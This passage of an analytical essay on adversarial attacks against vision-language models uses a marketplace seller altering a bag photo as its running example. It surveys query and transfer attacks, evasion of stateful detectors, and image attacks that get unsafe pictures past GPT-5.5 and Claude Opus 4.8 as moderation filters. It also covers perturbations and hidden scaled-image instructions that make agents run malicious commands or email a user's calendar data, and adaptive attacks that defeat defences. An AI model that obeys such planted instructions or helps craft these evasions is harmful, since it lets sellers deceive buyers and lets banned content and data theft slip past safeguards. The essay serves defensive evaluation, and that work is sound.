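| Zhao and colleagues | 808 | $1.03–1.42 |
| Guan and colleagues, if the service returned the probabilities they need | 50,000 | $64–88 |
| HardPatch, according to its settings | Up to about 80,000 | $102–141 |
| Changing one pixel value at a time, 20 steps | 6.8 million | $8,600–12,000 |

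Larger photos, longer answers and more expensive models would raise these costs. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* gives high query costs as a reason to study transfer attacks instead. That reason makes sense for researchers, who would pay $6,200 to $8,500 to run the 808-query attack on 1,000 photos and six models, but a seller with one expensive bag would pay little more than a dollar.

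With a rate limit of ten photos a minute, an attack that needs 808 queries would take 81 minutes, and one that needs 80,000 would take more than five days. Opening more accounts would shorten the wait, because the attacker can send all the nudged photos for one step at the same time, but the steps still have to run one after another.

### How a service can detect the queries

Ordinary sellers may upload several photos of a bag, but they rarely upload 808 copies that differ only in faint noise. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting such sequences by storing each account's queries and comparing each new image with earlier ones. They also showed that attackers could respond with a technique called query blinding, which disguises the queries to evade the detector.

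An attacker whose account is banned can open another. *Blacklight*, first released in 2020 and published in 2022, therefore compares queries from all accounts. It computes a set of short codes, called fingerprints, for each image and rejects queries whose fingerprints match earlier ones too closely. The 2023 paper *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports that such defences reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%.

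Later attackers learned to choose the direction and size of their changes so that no two queries looked similar enough to trigger the detector, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that these detectors are still insecure. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports a modified attack that evaded *Blacklight*.

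A service could lower the similarity threshold, but it would then reject more legitimate images. For instance, successive stills from a security camera can look like a query attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* proposes judging whole sequences of queries instead of single pairs, which makes an accidental match less damaging.

Researchers developed most of these detectors for image classifiers, so it's uncertain how well they work on VLMs. Attackers who see only the model's text output need to make larger changes to the image, which could make their queries harder to match. VISTA's queries cover large areas of each photo but leave the rest identical. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report results for 100 photo pairs at 121 queries each, or about 12,100 queries per commercial model, so any monitoring by the companies evidently didn't prevent the experiment.

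A detector also has to run on the system that receives the queries. If the marketplace's assistant runs on a commercial model, the seller can buy access to that model elsewhere and upload only the finished photo to the marketplace. The marketplace would then see nothing unusual, though its own image processing and system prompt might weaken the attack.

### When queries are worth the exposure

A few queries are useful in almost any transfer attack. The seller can craft five photos of the same bag on different surrogates, upload them all without looking suspicious, and keep one that works. If each photo had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one would work 92% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that resists one photo is likely to resist the others too.

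Sending hundreds of queries makes sense only if transfer alone often fails and the attacker can tell from the replies which changes help. VISTA succeeded against GPT-5 93% of the time without querying it, so 121 queries per photo added little. Querying would be much more attractive if the attacker could see the probability the model assigns to "leather". A seller who sees only text and could lose their shop if caught would do better to improve the surrogates first.

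The seller's wish to change only one detail may be a better reason to query. The replies show whether the altered photo also changed the colour or shape the assistant reports, which a surrogate can't reliably predict. But the papers on these query attacks didn't measure whether an attacker could change one detail and leave the rest of the description intact.

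## How realistic the targeted black-box attacker is

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues called their set-up the "most realistic and high-risk" one for attacks on vision-language models. In it, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights, wants a specific answer, can change the image only slightly, and can't change the text prompt. Zhao and colleagues warned that such an attacker might get past safety checkers, inject malicious code or take control of robots.

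A realistic attack is not necessarily a high-risk one. An attacker who has the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so black-box attacks can be the greater risk only if many more people can carry them out. Every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so targeted attacks can be the greater risk only if chosen errors do more harm than random ones. Whether either condition holds depends on the product.

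### Attackers without the weights

Zhao and colleagues tested only open models, so that others could reproduce their results. Someone attacking a product built on one of those models wouldn't need a transfer attack, because they could download the weights and run PGD on the model itself. A product that runs on a closed model can still contain open parts. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a part helps an attacker.

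The attacks targeted web agents, which are programs that use a VLM to browse pages and click, type and buy for a user. The attacker was an ordinary user of a shopping, classified-ads or forum site who could change one image or one piece of text in their own post. Some of the attacker's goals were the same as a seller's, such as making the agent report the wrong material, colour or price. Others required the agent to choose the attacker's product or put it in the cart. The perturbation budget for images was 16/256, and the altered image usually filled less than 5% of the page.

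Some agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each image in words for the main model. Wu and colleagues note that such components often run on the user's side and are likely to have open weights. The table shows how often agents based on GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker changed | Weights the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | None | 40% |
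| The photo, with an open captioner in the agent | The captioner's | 31% |
| The photo, with GPT-4o writing the captions | None (public CLIP encoders as surrogates) | 19% |
| The photo, with no captions | None (public CLIP encoders as surrogates) | 10% |

The attack on the open captioner put the attacker's text in 92% of captions. But the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 31% of cases, so changing the captions often wasn't enough to control what the agent did.

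The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 67% against agents that use black-box models. That figure comes from an attack on the older GPT-4V that uses the captioner's weights, so it isn't a black-box result for the whole agent. The rates also apply only to agents that see the altered content, because Wu and colleagues started each run at the manipulated listing or post. They also chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack.

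Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, gave their attacker the full weights of the agent's VLM, Llama 3.2 Vision. They studied agents that operate a whole computer by taking screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. The attacker alters one region of the screen, such as part of a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. In the tests, this region took up about a seventh of the screenshot. The altered region had to make the model write a complete malicious program word for word. One program overloaded the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website.

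Images computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Images computed on 12 requests and 12 screenshots worked on every new combination of request and screenshot when the model always picked the most probable token, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. They also worked in 40% to 98% of attempts with a different screen parser, the program that labels buttons and text for the model, as long as the model picked the most probable token.

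One image computed jointly on three Llama VLMs worked on all three in more than nine out of ten attempts, but it failed on a fourth VLM that was an earlier training stage of one of them. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That rate would have to include the chance that an agent sees the image and runs a model the attack works on.

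The first premise therefore suits closed products without open components, and understates what an attacker can do elsewhere. One argument for the premise is that attackers often don't know which model a product uses, and a photo that works on many models saves them from having to find out. So far, this argument applies to changing what a model recognizes in a photo, but not to exact commands, which have rarely transferred between models.

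### Evading a moderation filter

Someone who wants to publish a banned picture only needs the filter to let it through, whatever the filter classifies it as. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack for this use on UnsafeBench, a collection of images for testing moderation. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each picture contained a particular kind of unsafe content: illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. The attack used public encoders and a budget of 16/255, and didn't query either model while computing the changes to the pictures.

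Across the four categories, GPT-5.5 detected an average of 76.3% of the unaltered pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8's average detection rate dropped from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often supported their wrong answers by describing something harmless. They described violent pictures, for example, as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

GPT-5.5 missed 23.7% of the unaltered unsafe pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 34.3%, so someone with one of those pictures doesn't need an attack. Of the pictures each model caught when unaltered, the attack got at least 88% past GPT-5.5 and at least 98% past Claude Opus 4.8. The detection rates cover only unsafe pictures, so they don't show how many harmless ones each model would have blocked.

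More reasoning may not protect a model from these attacks. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 described altered photos, and O-Attack succeeded on 64% of them when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at high effort. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that reasoning helped.

These results are strong evidence that a black-box attacker can fool a model used as a filter, but weaker evidence that the attacker needs a target. O-Attack makes a picture resemble a chosen scene, but the models only answered yes or no, and with two possible answers, causing a specific wrong answer is the same as causing any wrong answer. Choosing a harmless scene may still be more reliable, since a picture that no longer looks like a knife fight could still look like some other kind of violence. A comparison with an untargeted attack would show how much the target contributed.

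A platform's moderation system may also be harder to fool than a single model asked one question, because it can use user reports and account history and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. The UnsafeBench test covers none of these.

On a marketplace, the second premise is easier to defend. Someone selling a bag can alter its photo and needs the model to give a specific answer, "leather". A rival might be happy with any false answer about the bag, but can't alter the photo.

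### When the change needn't be invisible

Someone who posts a banned picture wants other people to recognise it, but has little reason to hide the alteration from them and probably won't mind some faint grain. A user who asks an agent to find a cheap leather bag may never look at the pages it visits, so there may be nobody to notice an altered image. In both cases, the attacker could exceed the perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 that researchers use.

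A seller can also mislead the assistant with visible text. In Wu and colleagues' test, adding text to a listing worked in 40% of cases, compared with 10% to 19% for photos altered without access to any model's weights. The seller could write "full-grain leather" in the description, but a buyer who received a canvas bag could then show the marketplace the seller's false statement. If only the photo misleads the assistant, the listing contains no such statement, and the seller can blame the assistant. Wu and colleagues call this plausible deniability, and it is one of their reasons for considering altered images the more realistic threat.

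Attackers can also hide text in an image without computing gradients. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after software shrinks them for the model. Shrinking combines several old pixels into each new one, which can either reveal or weaken a hidden pattern.

In the main demonstration, a user uploaded such an image to Gemini CLI, a Google command-line assistant connected to other applications through the service Zapier. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The attack depended on a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. The user also had no preview of the shrunken image.

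Trail of Bits also got the scaling attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. The post gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked on these products.

The researchers didn't need any weights, but they had to find out how each system shrinks images. Their attack was black-box, targeted and hard for the user to see, which matches the first three premises. However, it relied on the scaling software and on the model's tendency to follow written instructions, so it isn't evidence that computed perturbations work on the same products. It also gives attackers a simpler way to achieve the same result wherever a system shrinks images. The method fails if a system passes images on at their original size, but a transferred perturbation might still work there.

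### Control of the image but not the prompt

The fourth premise fits the seller well, because the seller chooses the photo, while the buyer writes the question and the marketplace writes the system prompt. It also fits someone trying to get a picture past a filter, because the platform decides what to ask the model.

The premise doesn't fit people who attack an assistant they are using themselves, for example to get instructions for a weapon. They can rephrase the request, add more images and start a new conversation whenever the model refuses. An altered image is only one of their options, so a test with a fixed prompt may underestimate what they can achieve.

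Even a third-party seller may control more than the image, because the seller also writes the listing's title and description, which the assistant probably reads. In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the altered image relative to the screenshot and tested the attack when other text described the original image. The attack used only public CLIP encoders.

| Relative size of the altered image | Success without text about the original | Success with text about the original |
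|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 29% | 13% |
| 1/8 | 40% | 33% |
| 1/4 | 45% | 22% |
| 1/2 | 55% | 38% |

Text describing the original image lowered the success rate by 7 to 23 percentage points. This suggests that a listing titled "Canvas tote bag" would partly protect buyers from an altered photo. But a dishonest seller could truthfully title the listing "Everyday tote bag", which doesn't mention the material.

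The test also shows that a third party can have less control than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the altered photo was the only image the model received. On a web page, the altered photo appears alongside other photos, buttons and text, and the smallest images in the table had the lowest success rates.

### Photos taken by a camera

In all these tests, the attacker's image reached the system as a digital file or as part of a screenshot. If a buyer points a phone at the bag in a shop and asks what it is made of, the model receives the buyer's photo instead of the seller's file. To fool the model, the seller would have to change the bag itself, perhaps with a printed pattern or a label.

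This is harder in one respect, because the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. If the buyer steps back to twice the distance, each pixel of the new photo covers about four times as much of the bag's surface, so fine details average out, much as they do when software shrinks a photo.

A visible pattern on a bag looks like decoration, so the seller could use strong colours that would far exceed a budget of 16/255 in a digital photo. Because the seller has less control but can make larger changes, the success rate could be higher or lower than in digital tests, and those figures can't be assumed to hold for camera images. Zhao and colleagues' results can't be assumed to hold for robots' cameras either, despite their warning about robots, because their experiments used image files.

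### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all the attacks above to find out what was possible. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals use such methods. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence that any incident stemmed from adversarial examples or computing gradients.

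Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

One economic argument is that a real attacker chooses the method that works with the least money and effort. A 2021 competition illustrates this. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. The winners were also the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so a query count doesn't measure how much time people spend on an attack. Researchers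 rarely consider such expenses. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their search is even weaker evidence for VLMs, because they presented it in February 2023, before most people could use a VLM. Later that year, Zhao and colleagues still noted that OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-4's image input over safety concerns.

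A successful invisible attack may also never enter an incident database. A buyer who is told that a canvas bag is leather will probably assume the assistant made an ordinary mistake. To discover the attack, someone would have to suspect the photo and compare it with the original, which only the seller has. Known cases could therefore be rare even if attacks were common, but this is not evidence that attacks are common.

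Newer papers don't necessarily add independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such detectors, and that the features of network traffic are closely linked, so an attacker can't change them freely. Neither reason applies to the shopping assistant, because anyone can ask it questions and a seller can change each pixel separately.

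*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't use gradients. It suggests that they could still succeed by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. This reply is less convincing for photos, because random changes to hundreds of thousands of pixel values achieve far less than changes computed from gradients.

However, computing gradients for a transfer attack no longer takes much money or equipment. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card, and Nie and colleagues link to their code. A faster setting takes about 86 seconds and succeeded in 71.7% of cases on six commercial models, compared with 81.4% for the full version. Improving a photo with hundreds of queries would cost the seller little more than a dollar.

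Typing "leather" into the description still takes less effort than either. If the seller follows Apruzzese and colleagues' economic logic, they will alter the photo only if text doesn't work or is too likely to get them caught. A false description won't help someone get a violent picture past a filter that checks only the image, so that attacker may turn to computed changes sooner. Cropping the picture or covering part of it would still be worth trying first.

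Attackers also face whole systems, not just models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries.

Adding a component to an agent can make an attack succeed more often if the altered image also fools that component. Wu and colleagues tested this with an evaluator, which checks whether the agent has completed the user's task and can make it try again. The captioner attack succeeded 31% of the time without an evaluator. The rate fell to 25% when the evaluator received a clean description of the altered image, but rose to 36% when it received the manipulated description. The pattern was the same for an agent that chose its actions by searching through several options.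 The attack succeeded 26% of the time when the agent's scoring component was protected and 38% when it wasn't.

These works show that attacking a VLM with an invisible perturbation is possible and affordable. None of them documents a criminal, or anyone else outside research, doing so.

### Ranking the four combinations

The risk of an attack depends on how many people could attempt it, how often it would work and how much harm it would do. There isn't enough data to calculate that risk, so the ranks below are judgements, with 1 the highest risk. They cover computed changes to images. The first two settings use a closed model, and the third uses an agent whose model anyone can download.

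| | Moderation filter | Shopping agent | Open-weight deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, black-box | 1 (tied) | 1 | 3 |
| Untargeted, black-box | 1 (tied) | 3 | 4 |
| Targeted, white-box | 3 (tied) | 2 | 1 |
| Untargeted, white-box | 3 (tied) | 4 | 2 |

For the moderation filter, targeted and untargeted attacks rank equally because the platform either publishes the picture or blocks it. Black-box attacks rank first because few outsiders have the filter's weights, and the UnsafeBench results suggest that attackers don't need them. If the filter sorted pictures into several categories and the platform published only those labeled "safe", targeted black-box attacks would rank first alone, followed by targeted white-box attacks.

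For the shopping agent, targeted attacks rank higher than untargeted ones because the people who control the listings profit from specific errors. The black-box targeted attack ranks first because every seller could attempt it, although it worked in only 10% to 19% of Wu and colleagues' tests. If the agent contains an open captioner, the targeted attack that uses the captioner's weights should rank first and the black-box attack second, since an attacker with those weights succeeded in 31% of cases.

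In the open-weight deployment, an attacker who knows which model is running has no reason to use a surrogate. Targeted white-box attacks rank first because they can make an agent carry out chosen commands, as Aichberger and colleagues showed. Untargeted attacks rank second because they need smaller changes and can reliably stop the agent from working. If the model helped to steer a vehicle, untargeted attacks would rank first because almost any error could injure someone.

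Targeted black-box attacks matter more if the company has privately fine-tuned the model or doesn't reveal which model it uses. In Aichberger and colleagues' test, an image that forced exact commands failed even on a closely related model. An attacker without the right weights may therefore have to change what the agent sees instead.

A visible instruction in the listing would probably rank above all four combinations for a shopping agent like those Wu and colleagues tested. On GPT-4o, it worked more often than any of their altered photos, and the attacker needed neither a surrogate model nor a graphics card.

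## Which attacker a defence should be tested against

Researchers usually test defences against an attacker who has the model's weights and computes gradients, though the most likely attack on a shopping agent may be a line of text in a listing. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical", but give testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box ones. Researchers can estimate how often today's attackers will succeed by running realistic tests, but they need worst-case tests to look for a limit that also holds for attackers not yet seen.

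### Why the strictest test covers the other attackers

Suppose the marketplace's engineers add a defence and prove that no photo within 8/255 of the original draws a wrong answer about the bag. The set $U$ of permitted photos that draw a wrong answer is then empty. Because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, no permitted photo draws the answer "leather" either. An attacker's knowledge affects which photos they can find, but not how the assistant responds to a given photo. If $S$ is the set of successful photos that some attacker finds, with or without the weights, then

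$$S \subseteq U, \quad \text{so}\quad U = \varnothing \ \Rightarrow\ S = \varnothing$$

Likewise, if a successful photo exists for only 5% of the bags, no attacker with that budget can succeed on more than 5% of them.

A defence that withstands targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones. An assistant that never answers "leather" may still wrongly answer "paper". Withstanding a seller without the weights also doesn't show that a defence would withstand one who has them, since the first may have failed only because their surrogate models were poor. Malik and colleagues provide an example of both problems. They tested the VLM LLaVA at a budget of 4/255 with FARE, a version of CLIP's image encoder trained further to resist altered photos.

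| Attack on LLaVA with FARE | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Caption score of 117 |
| Untargeted, photos computed on plain CLIP | Caption score of 117 |
| Targeted, white-box | No target sentence in 75 attempts |
| Untargeted, white-box | Caption score of 35 |

A developer who ran only the transfer test, or only the targeted one, would have thought the defence nearly perfect. Transfer results also depend on the surrogate. At 8/255, photos computed on plain CLIP lowered FARE's score to 114, while those computed on another robust encoder lowered it to 97.

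The one-way argument holds only if the budget and success rule are the same for all attackers and the target is a wrong answer. An endless but correct reply, for example, doesn't qualify. The engineers must also rule out every attack, but a test only runs some. Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of proof for classifiers. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most frequent prediction, and formal verification checks the network mathematically but doesn't scale to large networks. Even a proof usually covers only particular inputs, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so a guarantee for 1,000 photos of bags doesn't extend to the next photo.

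### What a defender may keep secret

Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that an opponent may know everything except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to black-box threat models too. The attacker may lack the weights, but a defender can't reasonably assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret.

They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can extract it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a closed model do not qualify either, because a company whose weights leaked would have to train a new model.

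Randomness can meet both conditions if the system makes a new random choice for every input. The marketplace could crop each photo slightly differently each time a buyer asks a question. The seller may know how the system chooses the crops but can't know the next one. The seller can still compute a photo that works on average over many crops, as with unknown resizing. Carlini and colleagues warn that a huge number of possible random choices doesn't necessarily make the attack much harder, because an input that works for a moderate number of them often works for new ones.

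Drawing a new random crop for each query also gives the attacker more chances. If a photo works on 30% of crops and ten buyers ask about the bag, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will be told "leather". To check whether the randomness protects anything, a tester can first run the attack with the crop fixed. If it still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

### When the tester's gradients fail

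PGD needs a useful gradient, and some defences remove it without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the marketplace rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 118 to 119 has no effect, because both round to 112. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the tester records a success rate of 0%. But photos that fool the assistant can still exist. Raising the same value from 118 to 121 changes what the model receives by 16, because 121 rounds to 128.

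In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack on defences of this kind. If $g$ is the rounding step, the attack uses $g$ normally to compute the answer but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack got past several published defences. An attacker can also avoid the masked gradient by computing the adversarial photo on an undefended copy of the model, or by querying the defended model.

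Carlini and colleagues list signs that the attack used in a test isn't working properly. A black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, or a larger budget may not raise the success rate. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any photo into uniform grey, so if a model still answers well at that budget, the attack is faulty.

An attack can also be too weak without any masking. Malik and colleagues ran two versions of an attack on LLaVA with plain CLIP, which has no defence. Under the simpler version, the model answered about 35% of questions about photos correctly at 2/255 and 34% at 8/255. Accuracy barely fell when the perturbation limit was four times larger, which was a sign that the attack was too weak. The stronger version targeted several correct answers and ran a second round, at higher numerical precision, on photos that had resisted the first. At 4/255,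 it reduced accuracy from 76% to 0.5%.

### Defences tuned to known attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use, because developers tuned existing attacks to older defences. Past results support this view. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks.

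More recent defences have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested MetaSecAlign, which is meant to protect language-model agents from instructions planted in text. A fixed set of attacks had a success rate of 2%. The rate rose to 96% when the researchers searched for attacks that worked against this defence.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also tested defences against adaptive attacks, using manipulated web pages. Adapting the pages to a defence called SnapGuard raised the attack success rate on one agent from 15.9% to 80.6%. Across all defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on each of two agents. ICD, a defence that shows the agent examples of refusing to enter login details, held the rate to 46.7% on login pages but 69.8% overall, so it apparently helped most in the situation its examples covered.

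Neither paper's main results concern faint, computed changes to pixels, but Malik and colleagues report how well defensive prompts work against them. Earlier researchers had found that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the photo might be altered, made LLaVA much more robust. Against a stronger attack at 4/255, the best of four such prompts raised the caption score only from 3.0 to 5.3, compared with 126 without an attack.

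### Robust encoders and their cost

The most direct defence for a VLM is to train its encoder on altered photos. In adversarial training, developers look for the change that does the most damage and then adjust the weights θ to reduce that damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

FARE and a similar encoder, Sim-CLIP, are ordinary CLIP encoders briefly given such training on ImageNet. FARE's training lasts only two passes through the data, so that the encoder keeps most of what it learned before. For Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues instead took encoders that other researchers had trained on altered photos from a web collection of about a billion images, then trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them.

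All three robust encoders were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. The table shows results for LLaVA with each encoder under white-box attacks, using the larger of the two Robust-LLaVA versions.

| Encoder | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, untargeted attack at 4/255 | Accuracy on text in photos, no attack | Toxic outputs, jailbreak at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% | 573 |
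| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% | 274 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 34.6 | 24.9% | 238 |
| Robust-LLaVA | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% | 139 |

The jailbreak test paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. The share of toxic outputs fell from 48% with plain CLIP to 23%, 20% and 12% with the robust encoders. The comparison does not include unaltered images, so the prompts alone may have caused some of these outputs.

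The counts are also better read as lower limits, since plain CLIP produced fewer toxic outputs at 64/255 (503) than at 16/255 (573). At 128/255, FARE produced more toxic outputs (626) than plain CLIP (541), so its protection didn't extend to changes that large.

The loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the task. On three collections of questions about photos, average accuracy fell only from 57.8% with plain CLIP to 53.6% with Robust-LLaVA. On questions about text in photos, it fell by about 20 points, so an assistant that has to read the label inside a bag would lose a lot of accuracy.

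Adding plain CLIP as a second encoder restored most of the accuracy but made the model vulnerable to attack again. Under the simpler attack at 4/255, the caption score was 93 with the robust encoder alone and 18 with both, because the attacker could exploit plain CLIP.

A robust encoder also protects only the image, but the seller controls the listing's title as well. Vassilev and colleagues caution that defences against changes to one kind of input are unlikely to withstand simultaneous attacks on several, and that adversarial training may require too much computation as the number of combinations grows.

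### More reasoning as a defence

High reasoning effort didn't lower O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5, although longer reasoning might be expected to help a model detect an inconsistent photo. Nie and colleagues tested five levels of effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent reduction. On GPT-5.5, the average similarity between the model's description and the target rose from 0.601 without reasoning to 0.649 at high effort.

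Reasoning thus failed as a defence against a black-box attacker who had not planned for it. It may have failed because longer reasoning starts from the same misleading image vectors and elaborates on them. An attacker with the weights and the same budget can do at least as well. Even if the defence had worked in this test, an adaptive or white-box attack might still have defeated it.

### When protection against black-box attackers is enough

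The operator of a closed model can object that few outsiders will ever have its weights, while a robust encoder makes the product worse for every honest user. Carlini and colleagues accept part of this argument. If attacks are rare and their errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. Let $p$ be the share of photos that attackers alter, $\Delta s$ the reduction in their success rate, $H$ the harm of a successful attack, $c$ the loss in ordinary accuracy and $h$ the harm of an ordinary mistake. Ignoring the cost of training, the defence is worth having roughly if

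$$p\,\Delta s\,H > c\,h$$

Suppose the defence cuts the share of altered photos that fool the assistant from 100% to 50%, and a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If the defence lowers accuracy by 4 points, it reduces total harm once attackers alter more than 0.8% of photos. If it lowers accuracy by 20 points, the threshold is 4%. An operator who expects fewer attacks than that can reasonably choose a defence that lowers accuracy less but only makes transfer harder, or one that detects suspicious queries.

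Such a defence can be useful even if a determined expert could break it. Vassilev and colleagues note that testing before release can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort required beyond what would-be attackers can manage. They also name cropping, masking and blurring, the simple techniques that Apruzzese and colleagues found in their phishing data. A white-box test with a budget of 8/255 does not cover these techniques when they change pixels by more than that amount.

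An encoder can resist small computed changes well and still give only modest protection against a cruder attack. Malik and colleagues tested HADES, a black-box jailbreak that puts harmful words into an image as visible text and adds a generated harmful picture. It succeeded 62% of the time with plain CLIP, 56% with FARE and 45% to 48% with the two versions of Robust-LLaVA.

The argument for black-box protection is weakest where it relies on today's attacks. On the model Seed 2.0, M-Attack-V2 succeeded only 15.7% of the time, but O-Attack succeeded 49.2% of the time at the same budget. Nobody had to obtain the weights for that change. The operator therefore has to state which black-box attackers the claim covers:

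| What the claim must state | Example for the marketplace |
|---|---|
| Goal and success rule | The answer describes the canvas bag as leather |
| Permitted changes | Up to 16/255 per pixel value, with no added text |
| Knowledge | The image processing and the defence, but not the weights |
| Surrogate models | Any model whose weights were public on 1 October 2026 |
| Queries | Up to 500 per photo across all accounts, with text answers only |
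| Failure rate and test set | At most 3% of 1,000 bags that the assistant normally gets right |
| Cost to honest users | At most one point of ordinary accuracy |

The surrogate models are the hardest item to specify. O-Attack's success rate on six commercial models was 60.0% with one surrogate and 81.4% with three. A claim that covers only one named encoder is easy to test but gives little assurance against a seller who uses others. Covering all public models would make the claim more useful, but testers can only sample the possible combinations.

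The size of the test set also matters, because if no attack succeeds on 100 photos, the true success rate could still be about 3%. A claim about a defence that rejects suspicious photos should also include how many ordinary photos the defence rejects.

An attack that fools the assistant using a new combination of surrogates, all public on the stated date, would refute a claim about black-box attackers. An attack that uses leaked weights would not, because it falls outside the stated threat model.

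The operator also holds the weights, so unlike outside testers it can run the white-box test itself. If a strong adaptive attack with full access succeeds on 3% of photos, weaker attackers are unlikely to do much better within the same budget. If it succeeds on 90%, the black-box claim depends on attackers failing to find the same weaknesses.
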